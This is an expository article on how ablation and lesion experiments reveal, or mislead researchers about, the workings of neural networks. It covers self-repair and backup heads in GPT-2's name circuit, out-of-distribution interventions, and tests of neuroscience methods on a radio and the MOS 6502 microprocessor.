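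Some later results also depend on which values replace the removed parts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), components found on one range of inputs helped slightly more on that range than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the replacement values came from other inputs, but in none when they were averages, and it disappeared when they were zeros. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the inserted values, not from real specialisation. In its larger models, the circuits almost completely stopped working when everything else was replaced with zeros. With averages, circuit accuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.68 across the models.

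*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well removing one head at a time identifies the backup heads in GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.603 when zeros replaced the head's output, 0.691 with values from other inputs, 0.699 with random noise of a realistic size, and 0.753 with averages. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that faithfulness varied more with zeros than with averages. According to that paper, a circuit can score well under zeroing because the zeros removed other heads that were interfering.

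Other findings hardly change when the replacement does. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. When the researchers replaced the outputs of a few heads with zeros, averages or matched values, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of matched input in models of protein sequences. The choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it seemed to contain. Large effects may survive a change of replacement more often than small ones, but five studies of different models and tasks are too few to establish that.

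### States the network never enters

A network learns to handle the states that its training inputs produce. If an experimenter puts it into another kind of state, its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Researchers call this the *out-of-distribution* problem. As in Gregory's howling radio, every remaining part follows the same rule as before but receives abnormal input.

Replacing a unit's activity with zero clearly risks creating an unnatural state if that activity is always near 5. An average can be unnatural too, since a unit that is always at either 3 or 7 has an average of 5, which never occurs. Matched values each occur normally, but their combination may not. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with two numbers whose normal values fill a disc of radius r. If the first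 number comes from the rightmost point of the disc and the second from the topmost, the combined point is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc.

They also built a small network in which such a state produces the expected answer for the wrong reason. It has three hidden units, and a total output above zero means "class A". Each class has two possible inputs. To turn a B into an A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to the B input.

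| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds both times, but for the first B it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every normal input. A researcher who looked only at the totals would think they had found how the network recognises an A.

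Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions push real networks into unusual states. They stress that this can be harmless, for example when the difference doesn't affect later layers, and that they had no general way to tell harmless cases from harmful ones.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could become active when an intervention put the network in an unusual state. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which interventions had succeeded only because of these pathways.

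On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of how far the altered activity is from normal activity scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking out the false successes, where 0.5 is chance. The false successes were, if anything, closer to normal than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen did better by forcing every later neuron back into the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the network's preference for that answer disappeared. This method scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

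In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons being out of range. In one demanding test of unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. In that test, the researchers let a search algorithm look for a successful intervention but barred it from the activity most likely to carry the real signal. These figures suggest the problem is uncommon in ordinary patching of the older models. But the check is unreliable for abnormal combinations, and Liu and Chen didn't test zeroing, which may produce stranger states than patching.

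### Specific damage and general damage

Even with a sensible replacement, a large ablation can make a network worse at everything. Its failure on any one task is then weak evidence about the removed parts. A study of multilingual models shows how hard it is to rule out this general damage.

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used recordings of brain activity from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. They gave the same text to six language models and tested how well each model's internal activity predicted activity across the brain. Then they damaged the models and repeated the test.

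Cui and colleagues chose which connections to damage by training each model further on novels in each of three languages. They scored every *weight*, the strength of one connection, by multiplying its size by the total of its gradients during this training. The 1% of weights with the highest combined score across the languages formed the "core". Setting these weights to zero reduced the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity by 60.32%. They concluded that the core is necessary for the match between model and brain.

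The same lesion severely impaired the models' language. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 6.75 to 3,792,672.75. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model was much worse than random guessing. A model this damaged might fail to predict brain activity regardless of what the core normally does.

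Cui and colleagues offer two replies. The first is a control in which they ablated random weights. This can show that removing weights doesn't always have such a large effect, but their methods section doesn't explain how they chose the random weights. Random weights are also likely to be smaller and less influential than weights selected for their size and slope, so removing an equal number would do less damage. The second is that the losses were greatest in the brain's language areas. But the intact models also predicted those areas best, so the same proportional loss would cause the largest drop there. If a lesion halved every correlation, one of 0.30 would fall by 0.15 and one of 0.04 by only 0.02.

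The researchers acknowledge that neither reply settles the matter. They call for lesions of graded size and for controls that remove different weights but damage the model's language equally. Some invented figures show what these tests could add.

| Lesion | Language ability lost | Brain prediction lost if only general damage matters | Brain prediction lost if the core is special |
|---|---|---|---|
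| Core, 1% of weights | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Random, 1% of weights | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Random, 30% of weights | 90% | 60% | 20% |

The first two rows are the same under both explanations, so a random lesion of equal size can't show which explanation is right. The explanations differ only in the third row, where the damage is equal.

The smaller lesions, which removed weights that mattered mainly for one language, give better evidence. In Mistral-8B, each of these lesions worsened predictions most for native speakers of the matching language. General damage alone doesn't easily explain why the worst-affected group changes with the lesion. The separation is a matter of degree, though, because the English and French lesions each affected both English and French speakers more than Chinese speakers. A model that has become worse at French may also simply represent French text less well, in which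 case the lesion gives little evidence about any computation the model shares with the brain.

As a control for each circuit, Li and Subramani removed a random set of components from outside it, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. This is stricter than matching only the total number of components. MLP blocks made up about 4% of the components in one model but as much as 41% of a circuit, so an ordinary random set would have consisted almost entirely of heads. Their control still doesn't match the amount of damage the removals cause.

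*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what Cui and colleagues recommend. The researchers zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one part of one layer in five small language models. Another language model then checked the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Responses showed at least one symptom about equally often after lesions to attention (56.8%) and to MLP blocks (59.4%), but the symptoms differed. MLP lesions more often made the text vague or off-topic, while attention lesions did more harm to fluency and to the sound structure of words. This difference remained when the researchers compared lesions that had caused a similar number of symptoms. Replacing weights with their averages instead of zeros gave broadly similar results.

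General damage therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of lesion. Roll and colleagues still call a lesion a "controlled stress test" and don't claim that it shows what a part normally does. If an attention lesion makes speech less fluent, that doesn't show that attention is a module for fluency, just as the two lesions in Plaut's reading network didn't show that it had modules for abstract and concrete words.

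## Backups and interactions: what removing one part at a time misses

Matching lesions by severity helps researchers avoid mistaking general damage for the loss of a specific function. It doesn't prevent the opposite mistake of concluding that a part has no function because removing it causes no damage.

Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, and scores 100 on a test. If either part is enough for the full score, removing A costs nothing, removing B costs nothing, and removing both costs 100. If the system needs both parts, removing either one costs 100, and removing both also costs 100 because there is nothing more to lose. The *pairwise interaction* is the cost of removing both parts minus the two costs of removing one:

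I(A, B) = cost(A and B) − cost(A) − cost(B).

| How the parts combine | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Each adds 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| The system needs both | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |

Here a positive interaction means the parts can replace each other, and a negative one means they depend on each other. Someone who removed only one part at a time would report that neither part matters in the top row and that each accounts for the whole score in the bottom row.

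Testing pairs isn't always enough either. If a system has three parts and any one of them is sufficient, removing one or two doesn't lower the score, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Removing all three lowers the score by 100.

### Dividing the credit

The *Shapley value* is a common way to divide credit among parts that interact. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to share out what a group of players wins together. To calculate it, researchers remove the parts one at a time until none is left, and record how far the score falls when each part goes. A part's Shapley value is its average fall over every possible order of removal.

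Two parts have only two orders. If either part is enough, removing A first costs 0 and removing it second costs 100, so A gets 50. If the system needs both, removing A first costs 100 and removing it second costs 0, so A again gets 50. For two parts, the calculation reduces to

Shapley value of A = cost(A) + I(A, B)/2,

which gives 50 in every row of the table.

The shares always add up to the total, which is useful for ranking parts, and Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to artificial networks in *Neuron Shapley* (2020). But an engineer who wants to delete A to make a network smaller needs to know whether performance will drop by 0, 50 or 100. The engineer can't get this from the average over orders, because it combines the drop from removing A while B is present with the drop from removing A once B has gone.

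### How GPT-2 completes a name

The best-known backups in an artificial network are in the circuit for the Mary and John task. On this task, the smallest version of GPT-2 gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

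Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice ("John") and output the one that is left. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* signal that the name has appeared before. *Previous-token heads* and *induction heads* produce the same signal in two steps. The first group marks the word after the first "John", and the second group finds that mark. *S-inhibition heads* carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three *name-mover heads* then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

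The other two groups are harder to explain. Two *negative name-mover heads* lower the score of the name that the name movers raise. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the network from being too confident when it is wrong. Eight *backup name-mover heads* do little of the copying until somebody removes the name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how much these heads matter by setting their outputs to zero and recording the margin, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the other name. The margin was 2.57 in the intact network.

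| Heads removed | Costs of removing each alone, added up | Cost of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three primary heads, the name movers, lowers the margin by only 0.28. Removing the other group alone lowers it by 0.30, but removing both groups lowers it by 1.30. The interaction is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint drop. For a random set of eleven heads, the drops were roughly additive. This difference is evidence that the original eleven heads belong together, although none of them looks important when removed alone. About half of the margin survives without them, so they aren't the whole mechanism.

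If each group counts as one part, the Shapley values are 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. That nearly equal split gives a poor picture of the intact network, in which the name movers contribute far more to the margin directly:

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact network | Direct contribution, name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
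| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups account for only about half of the shift, although the usual summary is that they take over. Their contribution rises by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rises by 1.16. Those 133 include the negative name movers, which oppose the name and have less effect when there is less of it to oppose, so some of the apparent replacement is reduced opposition.

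The backups account for part of the repair. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond, the margin fell by a further 0.57. That is much less than the 2.2 or so that the network had made up, but other heads can also respond to the freezing, so dividing one figure by the other doesn't give the backups' exact share of the repair.

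Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the MLP blocks. The network still did the task well when they removed any one block after the first, but it failed completely when they removed all of those blocks together.

### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. It differs from the genetic compensation in zebrafish, where cells made more of a related protein, because the network's weights stay the same and its later parts respond within a single run.

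Thomas McGrath and colleagues gave the phenomenon its best-known name in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), after the monster that grew new heads. They removed whole attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another attention layer then had a larger effect. This surprised them, because protecting the model against damage that doesn't occur in normal use seems to waste parameters. They also asked whether an answer should be credited to the layer that produces it in the intact model or to the layers that compensate when that layer is removed.

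Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text, removing one head at a time from models of several families and sizes. They compared the change in the score for the correct next token with the change in the head's own direct contribution:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct contribution.

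If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes removing a head raised the score.

Some heads showed repair even when no later head or MLP block could have responded. The cause was normalisation. Before a transformer converts its running sum into scores, it divides the sum by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the change in score as

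(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution.

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change in score is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Normalisation makes up more than half of the loss, although no other component changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation might account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part came from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's contribution and cancel less when the head is removed. Different neurons did this on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

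### Removing the primary parts first

If a backup matters only when the primary parts are missing, an obvious test is to remove those parts and then test everything else. *Conditional Co-Ablation* does this twice for each candidate, once with the primary parts present and once without them:

score of u = size of u's effect with the primaries removed − size of u's effect with the primaries present.

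The method measures the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact network assigned higher probability. Without subtracting the second term, a part that is always important would rank highly even if it didn't back up any other part.

The paper also proves that some measurements on the intact network can't find a backup. The proof needs only a small example. Let the output be

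y = q + (1 − q)·b,

where q is 1 when the primary parts are present and 0 when they are missing, and b is the activity of a backup. An irrelevant part, n, doesn't appear in the formula. Both b and n are normally 1.

| Measurement | Backup b | Irrelevant part n |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the intact network | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the output in the intact network | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of removal, primaries present | 0 | 0 |
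| Cost of removal, primaries removed | 1 | 0 |

The backup and the irrelevant part have the same results in the first three rows and differ in the last, so only a score that uses the last row can distinguish them.

Removing the primaries changes another part's effect by the sum of all its interactions with them, including interactions among three or more parts. In the system where any one of three parts is enough, removing C after A and B causes a loss of 100, even though every pairwise interaction is zero.

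On GPT-2's name circuit, the method ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers. It scored 0.941, meaning a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head about 94% of the time. The best standard attribution method on the intact network scored 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers, without the subtraction, scored 0.758.

The result depended on removing the right heads. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This is a good control for general damage, because removing these heads disturbed the network about as much as removing the name movers but didn't expose the backups.

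The test may be circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. The researchers therefore made another list of five likely backups using only the intact network, choosing heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but normally contribute little. Their method scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for removing heads one at a time.

That control also shows that the proof covers only measurements made on each part separately. Comparisons between parts can do much better. With nothing removed, ranking heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers scored 0.93 on the original eight backups. The intact network evidently contains signs of the real backups but not of the imaginary one.

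The practical results are more mixed than the headline score. The method's top eight heads included only four of the eight documented backups, though that list of backups may be incomplete. When the researchers removed the top eight along with the name movers, the margins differed by an average of 0.99 from those measured after removing the documented backups, compared with 1.24 for random heads. In tests covering four mechanisms in GPT-2, the scores correlated only weakly with how much each head contributed to the repair, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads the method found did more damage than removing random heads, but the method beat ordinary one-at-a-time removal in only five, once by a negligible amount. It also requires someone to specify which parts are primary.

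### Repair as released opposition

Ahmad and colleagues, who regard every ablation as an intervention of unknown strength, explain most apparent repair differently. They think it comes from parts that were already counteracting the removed part. Removing that part also ends the counteraction, so the output falls by less than expected.

Their main experiments used four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, the "core", that carried between 53% and 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They then set the core's activity to

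a(λ) = m − (λ/2)·Δ,

where m is the midpoint between its activity on the statement and on the partner, and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own. The dose, λ, is 1 when the core is at its normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value.

The scale makes the usual replacements comparable. The unit in the earlier example has an activity of 5.5 for plural subjects and 4.5 for singular ones. Replacing its activity with the average is a dose of 0, and replacing it with the matched value, a complete swap, is a dose of −1. Replacing it with zero is a dose of −10, ten times as far from the midpoint as the complete swap.

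Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later neuron, or similar unit, contributed to the right verdict at each dose. Between −1 and 1, they describe the contribution as a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The intercept, *own*, is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal about the verdict. The slope, γ, is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. They call a unit a *counterweight* if γ is negative and a *relay* if it is positive.

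One counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B has an intercept of about −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. In the intact model it contributes −2.95, so it works against the right verdict. Its contribution is −1.79 at a dose of 0 and −0.63 at a dose of −1. Someone who compared only the intact model with a dose of 0 would see the contribution rise by 1.16 and might call that repair, although it still pushes the wrong way. Counterweights would also answer the puzzle about wasted parameters, since they are active whenever the model runs, not only during ablations.

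### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of the 81 units they tested follow the law (52 counterweights and 16 relays). To pass their test, a unit needed a slope that differed reliably from zero. This shows that the unit responds to the core, but a unit with a curved response could also pass.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the shape of the response by fitting the lines to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then running the doses halfway between. The predictions missed by a median of 9% of each unit's range. A curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements considerably better, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the line to be better than other smooth shapes. The line is a good approximation inside this range, but beyond a dose of −1 the responses level off and it fails. This matters because zeroing a unit often takes it well outside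 the range.

The researchers picked units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about networks in general. All the main results also come from one task, measured at one position in the text. Normalisation is a smaller concern, since it explained no more than 4.5% of the responses they checked.

They also tested the law on GPT-2's name circuit, where other researchers had already chosen the task and labelled the heads. They changed the dose of two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 7 in layer 10, one of the negative name movers, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. McDougall and colleagues had found that this head suppresses whatever token the network is about to predict.

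One of the three exceptions turned out to be an interaction. The other negative name mover responded along a curve, apparently because it receives much of the signal through head 7. When the researchers also controlled the dose of head 7, the curve became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. Head 7 had absorbed most of the change as long as it could respond.

### Telling a backup from a counterweight

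The two accounts are easier to compare in a made-up network whose first part adds 10 to the output. In one version, a second part subtracts 4 whenever the first part is present. In the other, the second part adds 4 whenever the first part is missing.

| | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the intact network | 6 | 10 |
| Output without the first part | 0 | 4 |
| Output without the second part | 10 | 10 |
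| Output without either | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of removing the first part | 6 | 6 |
| Interaction | 4 | 4 |

Removing the first part lowers the output by 6 in both versions, although it directly contributed 10. Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 4 in both, and the pairwise interaction is also the same. The versions differ in the effect of removing the second part, since the counterweight affects the output only while the first part is present and the backup only after it is removed.

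The score in *Conditional Co-Ablation* distinguishes the two cases. If the effects are squared for simplicity, the score is 0² − 4² = −16 for the counterweight and 4² − 0² = 16 for the backup, so a simple counterweight like this one would rank at the bottom. The heads that the method ranks highly had larger effects after the name movers were removed, which a release of opposition alone can't explain. Ranking heads by the rise in their direct contribution can't make this distinction, and when the researchers tried it, head 7 in layer 10 repeatedly appeared among the top eight.

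This doesn't refute the dose account, because the law allows for both versions. If the second part responds in proportion to the first, the counterweight has an intercept of 0 and a slope of −4, and the backup has an intercept of 4 and a slope of −4. Ahmad and colleagues would call both counterweights, because both slopes are negative. But the backup contributes 4 − 4 = 0 in the intact network, so a negative slope doesn't by itself show that a part was opposing anything. The neurons they feature in the true-or-false task do oppose the right verdict in the intact models. The slopes alone don't show whether the backup heads in GPT-2 oppose anything in the intact model.

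The real conflict is over whether a backup switches on. In a trained network the weights are fixed, so every part follows one rule before and after the ablation. If that rule is a straight line, the part was already responding to the primary before anyone intervened. If the rule is flat near the normal state and rises only after a large loss, the part really was dormant. Removing the primary completely can't distinguish these rules, because they agree at both ends:

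| Primary signal remaining | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup's contribution if it responds in proportion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Backup's contribution if it switches on below half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a version of this experiment, and the result favours the dose account. The researchers turned the three name movers down by a quarter at a time and measured the further damage from removing a documented backup. The average damage rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. But these are averages over eight heads and many sentences, and they could also rise this way if each head switched on abruptly at a level that varied between sentences.

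Head 6 in layer 10 would be a good place to look for a backup that works like a switch. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses it as the model case of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found that its slope was not reliably different from zero, which might also suggest a switch. But the two experiments aren't comparable, because the first removed three name movers, while the second altered only two and left the third free to respond. With a different reference point for the calculation, all ten heads, including this one, passed Ahmad and colleagues' test.

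To decide between the accounts, researchers would have to reduce all three name movers in small steps, hold normalisation fixed, and record each backup's response separately for each sentence. Ahmad and colleagues say that a part with almost no coupling to the primary in the intact network that becomes active under ablation would be evidence against their account, and they don't rule out that such parts exist. Until someone runs that experiment, "backup" seems a fair name for what these heads do once the name movers are removed, but "dormant" probably overstates how inactive they were before.

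### The cost of testing combinations

Under either account, the experimenter still has to choose which parts to remove together. GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. Testing them all at a billion sets a second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Conditional co-ablation avoids most of this computation if the researcher already knows the primary parts. With three name movers and 141 candidates, it takes 283 removals, compared with 567 for a version that tests each candidate with each name mover separately. If the primary parts are unknown, testing every set of three with each remaining head means removing every possible set of four heads, about 17 million in all. At the speed the researchers report for one graphics processor, that would take about four days. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the same search would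 take about 250 years and would still miss any function with five interchangeable parts.

The alternative is to test some combinations and predict the rest. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a small artificial system in which some parts were known to back each other up and others to work as a team, then trained a model to predict the effects of removals it wasn't trained on. Increasing the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut the model's average error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The model identified the backups well but didn't reliably identify the teams. Using a rule to choose informative pairs worked no better than choosing pairs at random.

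## Trying the methods on systems whose workings are known

Tomaszewski had built the backups and teams into the artificial system, so there was a right answer to compare the model's predictions with. Researchers who study brains rarely have one, but they can test their methods on a machine that engineers already understand and check whether the results match the engineers' answer. A wrong result is then evidence of a problem with the method, because the facts about the machine aren't in doubt. Chater and Ganis had done this on a small scale with their flip-flop.

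### Lazebnik's radio

The best-known version of the idea is Yuri Lazebnik's *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, and he worried that they understood it less as the facts piled up. His high school mathematics teacher had advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he chose a broken transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, roughly as many as the molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway. He imagined how biologists would try to repair it if they knew only that it was supposed to play music.

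"Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?" describes how biologists might study a radio. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory would find that the music stops without a long, extendable metal object, and name it the Most Important Component, or Mic. Another would find that its radios play without Mic but need a graphite object, which it would name the Really Important Component, or Ric. The two laboratories would argue until somebody found a switch that determines whether the radio needs Mic or Ric.

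| Switch position | Mic removed | Ric removed |
|---|---|---|
| First | silence | music |
| Second | music | silence |

Both laboratories reported their experiments correctly, but each wrongly assumed that its result would hold for every radio. Each result held only for one position of a switch that nobody had recorded. Lazebnik doesn't identify the two objects, but they are probably aerials for different wavebands.

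Even an experimenter who removed every component of a radio in turn would miss some faults. Old radios contain components that somebody has to tune, and a set can fail because several of them are slightly off, which can't be seen from their appearance or connections. Removing such a component shows that the radio needs it, but not how to set it. Lazebnik thought biologists needed a precise, quantitative language like the engineer's circuit diagram. His radio is a thought experiment, though, and he decided what his imaginary biologists would overlook.

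### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran real experiments on a more complicated machine, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then typically changes a number in one of its *registers* (small internal stores) or sends a number back to memory. A separate unit does the arithmetic. Engineers know which area of the chip does each of these jobs, how logic gates make up each area, and how transistors, which act as switches, make up each gate.

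An earlier project had stripped the casing off several copies of the chip with hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. Nobody played them, because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick. For each lesion, they forced one transistor to stay on and checked whether the system still drew the game's first frame.

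| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| Stopped no game | 1,565 |
| Stopped one game | 186 |
| Stopped two games | 200 |
| Stopped all three games | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so at least one of them is slightly wrong.)

By the usual logic of lesion studies, each of the 186 transistors in the second row is necessary for one game and unnecessary for the other two. Jonas and Kording suggested that one of them might be a Donkey Kong transistor, but called this reading "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which any program can use.

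Damage to a general-purpose part can stop one game but not others. A made-up fault in a circuit that adds two binary digits shows how. The circuit has two outputs, a sum digit worth 1 and a carry digit worth 2.

| Calculation | Intact circuit | Carry stuck at 0 | Carry stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 + 1 or 1 + 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that one game never needs to add 1 and 1 while it starts up, and that another game needs only that calculation. A laboratory that held the carry at 0 would see only the second game fail and would attribute the carry to that game, while a laboratory that held it at 1 would see only the first game fail and would attribute the carry to the first. Jonas and Kording tested only transistors stuck on, so a study of transistors stuck off would probably have produced a different list from their 186.

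The count of 1,565 apparently harmless lesions should be read with the same caution. A lesion counted as harmless if the game's first frame still appeared, so one that later froze the aliens or corrupted the score would have been included. The count is therefore an upper limit on how many transistors the games can run without.

### Recordings from the chip

Jonas and Kording also analysed the chip's activity as if it were a brain's, counting each switch from off to on as a spike. The firing rates of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, so a neuroscientist might have called them brightness detectors. But Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five such transistors they displayed was directly related to the pixel's brightness, and suspected that firing rate and brightness both simply changed between stages of the game.

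A unit's activity can mislead researchers about its importance as well as its meaning. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, examined this by perturbing many sites in toy examples and artificial networks. A hypothetical case with two units shows how it can happen. A unit with an activity of 10 contributes only 1 if the next stage multiplies it by 0.1, while a unit with an activity of 2 contributes 10 if the next stage multiplies it by 5. A researcher who only recorded activity would pick out the first unit, but removing each unit in turn would show that the second contributes more.

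The analyses of correlation did little better. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, which suggested that they worked independently, but a model that assumed independence failed badly for larger groups. Jonas and Kording then averaged the activity of whole regions and tested for *Granger causality*, in which one signal's past helps to predict another signal better than the second signal's own past does alone. The test correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But during *Pitfall* it did not detect the accumulator's known influence on the registers.

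A search for patterns across all 3,510 transistors found the clock that synchronizes the chip's operations and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of the chip, and someone who knew nothing about processors would be right to take an interest in them, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers or chooses the next instruction.

### Making the chip repeat one operation

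Jonas and Kording thought they could have learned more from the lesions if the processor had performed the same mathematical operation at every step, but they didn't do that experiment. A game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so losing any one of them can stop the game. A simplified chip with three units shows what a narrower task would add.

| Unit disabled | Game | Repeated addition | Repeated copying |
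|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction decoder | fails | fails | fails |
| Adder | fails | fails | works |
| Copying unit | fails | works | fails |

The game column doesn't distinguish the units, but the other two columns together identify all three. This supports reducing the input before removing parts. It also shows that one simple task isn't enough, because repeated addition alone can't distinguish the adder from the decoder. Reducing the input too far can hide faults. An experimenter who had the chip add only 0 and 1 would never notice a carry stuck at 0, so the numbers have to vary while the operation stays the same.

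Kording gave the same diagnosis in his slides for a talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, blaming the use of a "complex game instead of targeted instructions". He thought lesions could work if experimenters also switched parts on and off and chose stimulation that had only a few effects. He wrote "No idea!" about how to make the rhythm and Granger analyses work.

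In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes going further and driving small circuits directly. An experimenter could set a transistor's inputs and record its output, do the same for a logic gate, and work up to an adder. Testing every combination of inputs is feasible for surprisingly large units. A circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers and an incoming carry has 17 inputs, so there are 131,072 combinations. A computer could run them all, giving the experimenter a complete description of what the adder does without removing anything.

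All these proposals depend on knowing roughly what to look for. Jonas and Kording admit they could have searched for adders if they had known processors contain them. They avoided writing special programs for the chip because neuroscientists can't do the equivalent with an animal, and it is extremely hard to find a behaviour that needs only one of the brain's operations. An experimenter can show a cat a single bar of light, but nobody knows whether seeing the bar takes one operation or many.

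### Whether a chip is a fair test

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop in 2015, some neuroscientists said they'd had the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains contain many circuits that can take over when others fail, and that a microprocessor has far fewer. Brains also vary in how they respond to the same situation, and their connections change whenever they learn.

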